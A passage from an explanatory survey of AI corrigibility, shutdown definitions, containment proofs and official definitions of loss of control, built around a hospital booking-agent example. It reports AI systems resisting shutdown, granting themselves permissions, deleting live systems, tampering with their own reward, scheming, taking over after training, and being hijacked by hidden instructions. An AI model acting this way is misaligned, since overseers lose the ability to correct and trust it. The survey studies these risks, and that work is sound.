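If the AI always waits, she has to decide from the version alone. On version 1.0 she refuses, because −5 outweighs +3, and on version 2.0 she agrees. The average is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 7/4. So the AI bypasses her half the time, even though it fully shares her goals and she is perfectly rational.

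If the AI can tell the human everything it has seen, she can have the final say at no loss. But Garber and colleagues construct cases in which a smaller improvement, either giving the human more information or letting the two exchange a short message, means the AI defers less under the best policy. This is a reason for the hospital to show staff the whole change the agent wants to make and not just a summary, though that won't help a receptionist much if she can't read code.

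All these results assume a robot that is trying to serve the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that building such a robot is a difficult open problem, and Gans remarks that the game in effect removes his first condition. The game therefore explains well how an aligned machine might come to override people, but it helps little with a misaligned one. It also treats the human's choice as the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

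### Corrigibility

Another approach is to list what a machine must do to stay correctable. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues wrote that a "corrigible" agent must meet at least four criteria. It tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the failure. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or builds other systems.

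Designers have found it hard to get all four at once. One early proposal, utility indifference, gives the agent extra reward when somebody asks it to shut down, to make up for what it would lose, so it has no reason to resist. But it also has no reason to keep the off switch working, or to make sure that people can stop any other agents it builds. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving an agent five separate objectives in strict order, including deference, keeping the switch accessible and telling the truth, with the task last, so that no amount of success at the task can offset a failure of deference.

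*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a proof by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that suggests why the problem is hard. Thornley makes six assumptions about an agent's preferences, most of them standard in decision theory. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses its off button, it will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and if it prefers what it expects to happen when somebody presses it, it will try to get it pressed. It will leave the button alone only if it is indifferent between the two outcomes.

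One assumption is that the agent cares whether it has interfered with the button only because of the results. Thorstad says that some natural replies reject this. He also describes his dog dropping something when asked, though it presumably still likes the idea of eating it. If an agent's preferences can depend on requests in this way, it can want to carry on without resisting the button. Thorstad therefore thinks that such theorems need substantial further assumptions before they support fears of an existential catastrophe.

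### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turn much of corrigibility into a definition about behaviour, which has the advantage that nobody needs to know the agent's intentions. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could talk a user out of leaving, or open a new window after she closes the old one. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

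1. *Obedience.* If the human asks it to shut down, it does so with certainty. In symbols, P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1, where *H* = 0 is the request and *S* = 0 is the shutdown, including that of any agents it has created. The "do" means that this must hold even in situations where she wouldn't normally ask.
2. *Vigilance.* The agent behaves in such a way that she always asks for shutdown when, given the information she has, she would be better off with it. She may also ask more often than she needs to.
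3. *Caution.* Shutting the agent down leaves her no worse off, on average, than some neutral level, which Carey and Everitt set at zero: E[*U* with *S* = 0] ≥ 0, where *U* is her utility.

An agent that was only obedient could prevent anyone from asking it to stop, for instance by hiding what it was doing. An agent that was obedient and ensured vigilance could still make itself indispensable, so that no sensible person would ask it to stop. The second and third conditions rule out these strategies.

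Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent shuts down when it should, does the user no harm and preserves her autonomy. The first result follows almost immediately from vigilance, which means that the user asks the agent to shut down whenever she would be better off with it off, and obedience, which means that the agent does so.

The second takes one more step. When she asks for shutdown, she gets its value, and when she doesn't, letting the agent continue is at least as good. On average she therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution guarantees that the average value of always shutting down is at least zero. "No harm" here means no loss on average. A particular user may still suffer a loss, and harm to other people counts only if she cares about it.

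Carey and Everitt use a condition called non-obstruction to show that the agent preserves autonomy. Suppose the human changed her mind about what she wanted and behaved accordingly. An agent is non-obstructive if, after any change in a given set, she would do at least as well with it running as if it were shut down. They prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that doesn't undermine her vigilance. But non-obstruction doesn't require caution, so a non-obstructive agent may still be indispensable.

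They also define shutdown alignment, under which the agent shuts down whenever this would be better for the human, whether or not she asks. It needs less supervision but protects her less, as the table shows.

| | Stops when asked | Stops when that is better for her | Still serves her if she changes her mind | Safe to switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown instructability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
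| Non-obstruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Shutdown alignment | Not necessarily | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

One version of the chatbot manipulates the user, works out from her response what she really wants, and then does the opposite of what she asks. It stops exactly when it should, so it is shutdown aligned. But if she came to care only about being obeyed, its value to her would be −1, whereas shutting down would give 0. By Nyholm's account, she would still have some control over it because it tracks her wishes. Carey and Everitt's theorem gives a reason to disagree, at least for people who expect to change their minds.

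*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a weaker definition, which counts an agent as not resisting shutdown if it eventually shuts down. One limitation stated in the paper is that such an agent could still resist for a while, or improperly influence the decision to stop it.

The stronger definition is hard to put into practice because vigilance and caution both depend on what is truly good for the human. Carey and Everitt admit that if designers could write that down, they could build a machine to pursue it and would hardly need instructions. They hope other methods will come close, such as having AI advisers debate a plan, or penalising actions with large or irreversible effects. The proofs also require vigilance with probability one, and no real user is that attentive. Even "shut down" needs defining if the system runs an electricity network or has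 passed its work to other agents.

The definition also permits some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating somebody into giving it more computing power, as long as people were better off overall.

The hospital's agent might pass the test in version (c), because nobody asked it to shut down and the patients were probably better off with it running. Shutdown instructability doesn't cover other orders, such as the one not to change its permissions, so a hospital that adopted the definition would have to cover those separately.

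The third condition, caution, is more useful here. If nobody on the staff can run the bookings by hand after three years, switching the agent off will harm patients, so the agent no longer meets the condition, although its behaviour hasn't changed. Carey and Everitt stress that an agent is shutdown instructable only relative to a particular human and interaction. A supplier therefore can't certify the agent once and for all before delivery.

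### The order "Disobey!"

Some writers argue that a sufficiently advanced AI cannot meet any definition of this kind. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy begins with explicit control, under which a machine does literally what it is told. If such a machine is given the order "Disobey!", he says, it is uncontrolled whatever it does, because obeying the order means disobeying, and disobeying also goes against the order.

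The paradox shows that no machine can carry out every possible order. Soldiers and waiters can't either, but we don't consider them out of control for that reason. A machine told to "Disobey!" could report that the order made no sense and wait for the next one. If it then shut down when told to, it would still satisfy Carey and Everitt's obedience condition. The argument works only if control means obeying every possible order, and Yampolskiy himself thinks such obedience would be undesirable.

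He uses different arguments for the other types of control. Under delegated control, a machine might follow the wishes of a wiser, idealised humanity, but he says it would then be serving somebody other than us. He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises that fall between the extremes and guarantee neither safety nor control.

He concludes only that people can't have both with 100 per cent certainty, and hardly anything is 100 per cent certain. He also allows that a system that balances the two could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. He rejects even a limited risk to human survival, but that is a judgement about how much risk to accept and doesn't follow from the paradox.

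### Programs that check programs

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, have a proper theorem. It uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or go on for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly for every program and input. The argument then runs as follows:

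1. Suppose there is a checker that can always tell whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input. Write a new program that first runs *T* on that input in isolation, where it can't hurt anybody, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm exactly when *T* stops, because only then does it reach the harmful part.
4. The checker could therefore tell us whether any program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so there is no such checker.

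*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a more direct argument. Somebody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then behaves badly if the verdict is "aligned" and well if it isn't. The checker would be wrong about that program whatever its verdict.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, assuming that it can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. Under their strict definition of containment, the control method must stop the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm, *and let it run otherwise*. The theorem rules out a perfect method, which would never let a harmful program run or stop a harmless one. It doesn't rule out a cautious method that stops every program it can't show to be harmless. Such a method would never let a harmful program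 through, though it would also stop many harmless ones.

The theorem is also about all programs at once. A single program is never "undecidable", because it either does harm or doesn't, and people may well be able to find out which. Turing's proof doesn't prevent us from knowing that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless.

People can sometimes solve part of a problem that remains undecidable in general. For example, a "busy beaver" is the simple program of a given size that writes the most marks before stopping, and no general method can identify one. In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues noted that about 40 programs of the five-state size were still unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of them with a computer-checked proof. This confirmed that the record holder, which writes 4,098 marks in 47,176,870 steps, is the five-state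 busy beaver.

Engineers use the same freedom when they verify restricted programs, as Alfonseca and colleagues say they do for train scheduling. Melo and colleagues want to build AI in this way, from parts and operations already proved safe. They point out that an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation and then stops. If its input is *L* bits long, somebody could in principle test all 2^*L* inputs. With 10 bits that is 1,024 tests, but with 300 bits it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a decidable problem can still be impossible to solve this way in practice.

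Melo and colleagues' more practical suggestion is a filter that checks each output and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. But somebody has to specify what counts as bad, which is much of the original difficulty. Also, when the network runs in a loop, as it does in an AI agent, it may no longer be guaranteed to stop. They would restore that guarantee with a counter that ends the loop after a set number of steps.

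Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, answers that this gives people too little. He accepts that they can check one fixed, finite system, though the check may take impossibly long. But he proves that no method can certify safety across all possible finite systems, and that no algorithm can always tell whether a safe system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. He argues that using a second AI as supervisor doesn't help, because an AI able to audit a general intelligence would itself be a general intelligence and need its own supervisor. Only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing stays certified automatically, and he calls such a system narrow.

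His theorem about self-modification again covers all systems at once, but developers could build one that accepts only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such restrictions and says they sacrifice generality. In his sense they do, because the system would have to reject some useful changes that nobody could prove safe. But it might still be far cleverer than people at everything they cared about.

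These proofs still show that no tool can correctly determine, for every possible AI, whether it is safe, so a regulator who demanded one would be demanding the impossible. Whatever method of proof people adopt, it will be unable to prove some safe systems safe. Alfonseca and colleagues also doubt that existing verification methods could handle a machine that takes in the whole world and works on problems like poverty or epidemics. They concede that people happily use phones without any proof that an app won't start a nuclear war, but they don't think it obvious that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. None of this shows that a superintelligence would do harm, or that people couldn't stop it.

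Without predicting everything the agent might do, the hospital's IT staff could put the permissions behind a small, fixed program that refuses every request from the agent to change them. A program that simple could readily be proved correct. The proof would still hold after any update to the agent, provided that the agent couldn't bypass the program or alter it the way it altered the permissions file in version (c). Even if the program worked perfectly, it would not have prevented version (a), because the agent had permission to delete those appointments.

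## Deciding when control counts as lost

In version (c) of the hospital example, the booking agent gave itself permission to edit the rota. Suppose the head of IT finds out a week later, when the agent is working well and the double-booking has stopped. Correcting the permissions file would take a minute. Is that enough, or should the hospital also report that it lost control of an AI system? Under one American bill the hospital did lose control, but under most other official definitions it didn't come close to doing so.

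### The official definitions

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 defines loss of control as one or more AI systems running "outside of anyone's control", with "no clear path" to regaining it. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) changes the second condition, requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

The 2025 wording depends on whether people know how to regain control, while the 2026 wording depends on how much regaining it would cost. Suppose an AI has copied itself into data centres on four continents, and everybody agrees that shutting them all down for a month would stop it. The 2025 wording arguably doesn't apply, because there is a clear path to regaining control, but the 2026 wording does, because the shutdown would be ruinously expensive. Now suppose engineers spend an afternoon with no idea how to stop a runaway agent,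 then find a cheap way to do it. During that afternoon they had lost control by the 2025 wording, but not by the 2026 one.

The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, uses the 2025 wording. Its first edition gave artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people) as an example of the systems covered. The 2026 edition drops the example and adds that people can lose control by passively ceding it.

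The European Union's code of practice sets a lower bar. It refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities is enough, even if people can later regain it. Stix and colleagues compared many of these definitions for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They point out that a user arguably can't reliably direct a model that cheats to get a high score on a test. They doubt that the code was meant to cover such cases, because it classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market.

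RAND, an American research institute, describes human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI adequately, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results.

In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill under which the Department of Energy would assess the likelihood of loss of control. The bill counts control as lost if an AI does any one of seven things: acts against its instructions, breaks its operators' rules, changes safety constraints without authorisation, exceeds its intended scope, pursues unintended goals, subverts oversight or shutdown, or "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". Only the last item mentions harm. A court might take "otherwise" to mean that the other six must be harmful too, but the bill doesn't say so.

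California's Senate Bill 53, by contrast, counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, counts control as lost only when an AI has strayed so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, contain or undo the unwanted results.

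| Definition | AI it assumes | Can people regain control? | Harm it requires | Does passive loss count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | General-purpose | No clear path | None stated | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | General-purpose, well beyond that of early 2026 | Only at extreme cost, or never | None stated | Named, but treated separately |
| EU code of practice | General-purpose | Not stated | Significant impact on the EU market, as a systemic risk | Not stated |
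| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Advanced | No clear path | None stated | Yes |
| RAND | General-purpose and autonomous | Not stated | Potential catastrophe | Not stated |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Any | Not stated | None, except in the last item | No |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | The most capable models | Not stated | Death or bodily injury | Not stated |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Any with a human operator | The operator can't undo the results | Unwanted outcomes | No, the AI must first stray from its limits |

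Version (c) meets the bill's definition, because the agent changed a safety constraint without authorisation. It also meets a literal reading of the EU code, because the agent changed its permissions after the staff told it not to. It doesn't meet any of the other definitions, because the staff can easily correct the file and nobody was hurt.

The phrase "anyone's control" matters if somebody steals an AI system. An AI that obeys the thief is under somebody's control, so it falls outside the definitions of loss of control in both editions of the *International AI Safety Report*. But the rightful operator may be unable to prevent or undo what it does, in which case Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' definition would cover it.

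### Deviation, bounded loss and strict loss

Stix and colleagues looked to other industries for a better definition and found little agreement. In aviation, loss of control can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or losing track of radioactive material. The aviation sense is useful because, unlike most of the AI definitions, it doesn't depend on how hard recovery is, so a pilot who regains control after ten seconds still counts as having lost it.

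Stix and colleagues then reviewed 130 works to find out what people who write about AI mean by a loss of control. They looked for passages that explained in detail how an AI might bring about some outcome. Forty of these scenarios fitted at least one of four definitions (those in the EU code, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and the first Singapore Consensus). Only 12 were concrete enough that the cost of the damage could be estimated. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two involve engineered pandemics, and two involve disruption of critical infrastructure. The rest are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

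They plotted the 12 scenarios on a graph. One axis is severity, meaning how many people the event affects and how badly. The other is persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Economic cost stands in for both, on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Extinction, which they estimate would cost $550 trillion, therefore scores 100. They took their lower boundary from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. That is about $1.4 billion after inflation, which scores 100 × 9.15 ÷ 14.74, or about 62. The least costly of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion and scores 71.

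The two boundaries give three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain. Stix and colleagues' examples are real. A coding agent wiped a company's live database after being told not to change anything, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought a product when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest one.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here. In one, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people manage to take the systems offline.
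- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, and the main example is extinction.

Stix and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for the second and third degrees. They argue that no concrete scenario falls below the national threshold, so the literature doesn't use the term for smaller events. This is weak evidence, because people who write scenarios to warn others about AI have little reason to describe an incident that only wastes someone's afternoon, even if they would call it a loss of control.

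The graph also contains less information than it seems to, because Stix and colleagues couldn't estimate persistence separately and used the same cost for both axes. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal, and the graph can't show a terrible disaster that is over in a day or a mild one that never ends. Gruetzemacher notes that people might permanently lose control without dying out, and might live on as a marginal species. That future would be as persistent as extinction, but its cost is hard to estimate.

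Stix and colleagues accept that cost may be an imperfect proxy, and suggest that later researchers might try measures of health or wellbeing. They also admit that extinction is unusually easy to price, which may have given it too large a share of the 12. They left human disempowerment out of their study because its effects are so uncertain.

A more basic difficulty is that cost measures harm, which can occur without any loss of control. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that it cost America's largest companies $5.4 billion, well above the national threshold, but the update had no goals and did not resist anyone. Conversely, an AI that had escaped and was quietly renting its own servers might have cost almost nothing so far, so it would score low on persistence even if it were very hard to catch.

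### Sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment

Most accounts of active loss of control end with an AI seizing power. Uuk and colleagues summarise several, including one by Ajeya Cotra in which a model works out that it is in training. It behaves as its trainers want until they trust and deploy it, and takes power later. Leonard Dung argues for a similar conclusion in four steps. First, people will be able to build AI that could disempower humanity by 2100. Second, they will build it, because holding back alone would put any company or country at too great a disadvantage. Third, it will be misaligned, because alignment is difficult. Fourth, it will try to disempower humanity, because power helps with almost any goal.

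Anyone who rejects one of these steps can reject the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts do, either because they think AI will never be capable enough or because they expect monitoring to catch it in time. For active loss to occur, Bengio and colleagues say, an AI must be able to undermine control and tend to do so, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. The AI may not have to be perfect, though. Apollo Research's map of such threats assumes that the AI schemes, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developer doesn't share, but not that it carries out every action flawlessly or unnoticed.

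In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a way of losing control that requires no scheming. According to *Signals in the Noise*, their central claim is that even small, steady improvements in AI could eventually disempower people by weakening their influence over the systems that run society.

The argument is that those systems serve people as well as they do because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and companies need workers and customers, so neither can ignore people entirely. If AI does most of the work, they will need people less. Citizens could still vote and complain, but striking or refusing to serve would no longer have much effect. Countries that rely on oil revenue may offer a partial comparison, since a government that doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes often has less reason to listen to them. The effects can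 also reinforce one another. For example, companies that have replaced their staff could use the profits to lobby for rules that make replacing people easier.

People might notice that they are losing control and stop, but each company or country that stopped would fall behind those that carried on, and the people with most to lose would have less and less power to insist on stopping. Whether people who freely choose each step have lost control depends on the definition. Carlsmith counts control as lost only when AIs that have gone rogue become dominant, so by that definition they have not. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, as Uuk and colleagues describe it, counts control as passively lost when competition or trust leads people to hand important decisions to AI, and those decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee.

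There is some evidence of passive loss on a small scale. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors became about 6 per cent worse at finding tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. In an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions, they were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort. These findings show people losing the skill and the inclination to overrule a machine that isn't trying to undermine them, though on a scale far short of the disempowerment of humanity.

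The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not cover any of this, because every item on its list is something the AI does. The EU code might cover it, since a workforce that has forgotten how to direct a system has lost the ability to direct it. Gruetzemacher includes gradual disempowerment but classes it as accidental, along with groups of AI agents that interact too fast for people to oversee. He recommends circuit breakers for accidental cases, similar to the automatic trading halts used when a stock market falls too quickly. That seems right for the fast agents, but it is harder to see what the breaker would be for a country that no longer knows how to run its hospitals without AI, because it couldn't safely switch the AI off.

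The gradual and sudden kinds can also be stages of the same process. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) borrows Hemingway's description of going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly." Suppose the hospital's agent misbehaves in the same way twice, once in its first month and again after staff have forgotten how to manage without it. Under the 2026 wording, only the second case could count as a loss of control, because only then might regaining control be extremely costly.

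### Two ways to get the threshold wrong

A threshold that is too low makes the term useless. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If one in a thousand of them saw a chatbot ignore an instruction in a given week, that would count as at least 700,000 losses of control under the Hawley-Blumenthal list, and an official would be unlikely to find the serious one among them. Stix and colleagues add that false alarms could make people sceptical of the whole subject.

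If the threshold is too high, nobody has to report anything until it is too late to help. California's injury condition excluded the hack of Hugging Face in 2026. A rule that required reports only once control was impossible to regain would be worse. People can hardly know that it is impossible until they have tried everything, and after such a loss nobody may be left to report it. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem", since people may be unable to say when it happens, especially in advance. They accept that some deviations they don't count as loss of control may be early warnings of something worse.

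If the threshold for loss of control is based on the cost of recovery, whether an incident crosses it also depends on how well people have prepared. Gruetzemacher argues that measures such as fitting power stations with physical shutdown switches that only humans can operate could make some impossible recoveries merely very costly. By the same reasoning, good backups and practised staff could make a very costly recovery much less so. The same AI might then cause a loss of control in one country and only a brief disruption in another. This makes sense if governments use the definition to decide where to send help, but less sense if a developer uses it to judge whether its model is dangerous.

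Tkeshelashvili and colleagues avoid choosing a single threshold. They adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks, and watch for seven indicators:

- scheming
- manipulation of people
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that worked in training but does harm elsewhere
- drift, in which a model's alignment gradually decays in use

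The warning level depends on where these appear and how often.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
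| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm on a large scale |

Version (c) is level 2 on this scale, because gaining extra permissions is one of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' examples of unauthorised acquisition, and this is a single case in real use. If the agent had also lied about the change and hidden the evidence, one clinic would have produced three indicators, as well as strategic concealment and perhaps some measurable harm. These all belong to level 4, but there would have been no widespread incidents, and the scale doesn't make clear whether level 4 requires all its conditions or only some. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also say that all seven indicators have already appeared, in cases drawn from experiments, academic research and real use. By the wording of the scale, that means at least level 2.

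Despite these gaps, a graded scale has an important advantage because it separates what to call an event from whether to report it. A law could keep the term "loss of control" for disasters and still require developers to report much smaller events. *Signals in the Noise* recounts that in December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, given a routine bug to fix, decided to delete and rebuild the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Few people would call that a loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' sense, but a regulator would probably still want to hear about it.

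### What the tests measure

A definition of lost control is of little use to a regulator if nobody can test for what it describes. Uuk and colleagues examined accounts of how people might lose control of a power-seeking AI and identified eight properties such an AI would need. They then reviewed how well 19 studies had tested for those properties, but their review leaves out passive loss of control.

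They graded each study on three kinds of validity, which a test by Lynch and colleagues illustrates. The researchers told 16 AI models that they were about to be shut down. Construct validity is whether a test measures the right property. It was doubtful here because a harmful act was the only way for the model to protect its goal, so the model may have been solving the puzzle it was given rather than trying to survive. Content validity is whether a test covers the whole property. This one covered sudden crises but not quieter kinds of self-preservation, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources. External validity is whether the result would hold in real use, where models rarely face such a clear-cut dilemma.

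Three of the authors graded each study as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient on each kind of validity, and settled differences by majority vote. A study with any insufficient grade counted as speculative. If a study's grades were mostly doubtful, they rated the property "weakly plausible", or "weakly implausible" if the study had found evidence against the property. If the grades were mostly reasonable, they could rate it "highly" plausible or implausible. Some studies tested more than one property, so there were 25 assessments. The last column of the table gives the verdicts that stricter and more generous graders might have reached.

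| Property | Assessments for and against | Verdict | Strict to generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (acting and planning independently) | 3 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
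| Persuasion | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how people score it) | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and when it is being tested) | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
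| Strategic deception | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. A few models then rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, which nobody had taught them to do. This happened less than 1 per cent of the time, but further training didn't eliminate it. The two studies of replication disagree, partly because one tested a few connected scenarios and the other tested many separate steps.

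Uuk and colleagues sum up the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", stressing that this describes the quality of the evidence and isn't an estimate of probability. The summary is still a little odd, because they say the threat accounts treat these properties as necessary for loss of control. If all of them were necessary, the case could be no stronger than its weakest part, situational awareness, at "weakly implausible". More likely, some of the properties aren't strictly necessary. For example, an AI doesn't need to copy itself if people are happy to keep running it.

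No study earned a reasonable grade for external validity. Uuk and colleagues suggest that no study of the most dangerous properties ever will, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI can escape would mean letting it try. A regulator who insisted on such evidence might not get it until an accident had happened. Under the review's rules, however, a study needs reasonable grades on only two of the three kinds of validity to reach a "highly" verdict. One study did so without a realistic setting, though it found evidence *against* situational awareness. Better laboratory tests could therefore strengthen the evidence considerably in either direction.

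The verdict is also out of date, as Uuk and colleagues warn. They stopped searching for studies in August 2025, and the models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier. Newer evidence has already superseded the finding on situational awareness. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests. When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's outputs often mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo concluded that its results couldn't show whether the model was aligned. This also casts doubt on other tests, because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

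Evidence from real use has grown too. According to *Signals in the Noise*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 183,000 chatbot conversations that users had shared publicly. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, with the monthly number rising almost fivefold. These incidents happened outside the laboratory, which answers one of Uuk and colleagues' main complaints. But people tend to share the conversations that alarm them, and some of the increase may reflect more users or more sharing. The think tank calls the project its Loss of Control Observatory, but a scheming chatbot that its user can close hasn't caused a loss of control as either edition of the *International AI Safety Report* defines it.

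Evidence about misuse can also be relevant to loss of control. Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because the model is skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that policymakers shouldn't see the model only as a tool that criminals might misuse. An AI that can break into other people's systems might also be able to escape from its developer's systems.

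Most of these tests still don't measure what the definitions describe. Uuk and colleagues say developers have lost control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, but the eight properties are mostly abilities that might help an AI cause this. Li and colleagues' experiment, in which an agent broke the stated restriction in most of its tasks, came closer to measuring what the EU code defines. The result is good evidence that people couldn't reliably direct that agent, at least on tasks designed to be difficult.

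Testing a model alone can't show whether regaining control would be extremely costly, because that depends on the people and equipment around the model. The Institute for Security and Technology has run two exercises in which participants acted out an AI crisis, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say these revealed a gap in what people knew about the consequences of losing control. The hospital could run a similar exercise by switching off the booking agent on a quiet day and timing how long staff take to get the clinics running without it.

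## Drawing a line between safety and security

When the hospital's booking agent stops working, the people who have to prevent a repeat care more than the receptionists do about whether it made a mistake or an outsider tricked it. Preventing accidents and resisting attacks usually take different skills and often fall to different departments, so somebody has to decide which failures each department handles.

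For a long time, safety and security were fairly easy to tell apart in industry. Kriaa (2016), a thesis on industrial control systems, describes how operators once ran their plants with mechanical and electrical devices, and safety analysts considered only broken components and software errors. Then the operators installed standard software and connected it to networks, which gave attackers a way in. Stuxnet, malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plants, became public in 2010. An attacker could now cause what looked like an industrial accident.

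### Cause and direction

Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, compared the definitions of safety and security in three sectors: the power grid, nuclear power generation, and telecommunications. They found inconsistencies and overlaps. Their framework pulls apart two contrasts that people tend to run together, and its name is made up of the initials. One contrast is between harm to the *system* and harm to its *environment*, meaning the people and things around it. The other is between *malicious* and *accidental* causes. For the hospital, the combinations look like this:

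| | By accident | On purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The environment harms the system | A burst pipe floods the server room | A hacker wipes the agent's code |
| The system harms its environment | The agent misreads a request and deletes three hundred appointments | A member of staff has the agent cancel an enemy's operation |

Defining security by cause separates the columns of this table, while defining it by direction separates the rows. Both definitions make the hacker a security problem and the misread request a safety problem, but they classify the other two cases differently. The flood is a safety problem and the cancelled operation a security problem if security is defined by cause, and the reverse is true if it is defined by direction.

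Kriaa uses both contrasts for safety, associating it with accidental risks that start in the system and harm its environment, but defines security by malice alone. A flood that damages the system fits neither definition, because it starts in the environment and isn't malicious. In practice, security departments plan for floods, since a flood can disable a server just as an attack can.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study how to justify confidence in critical systems, write that safety traditionally concerns what a system might do to its environment, while security concerns what the environment might do to the system. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, recommends this as a simple way to see the difference but says it isn't a complete definition.

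One reason it's incomplete is that a single incident can involve harm in both directions. In version (b) of the hospital example, an outsider subverts the agent with a hidden instruction, and the agent then deletes patients' appointments. Safety measures can also let attackers in. Zhao mentions emergency maintenance passwords, which let engineers into a machine quickly when something goes wrong but work just as well for attackers.

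The answer also depends on what counts as part of the system. If the system is the booking software, the patients are part of its environment, and in version (a) the system harms its environment. If the system is the whole hospital, the same deletion happens entirely inside it. A contract that uses this criterion therefore needs to say what the system includes.

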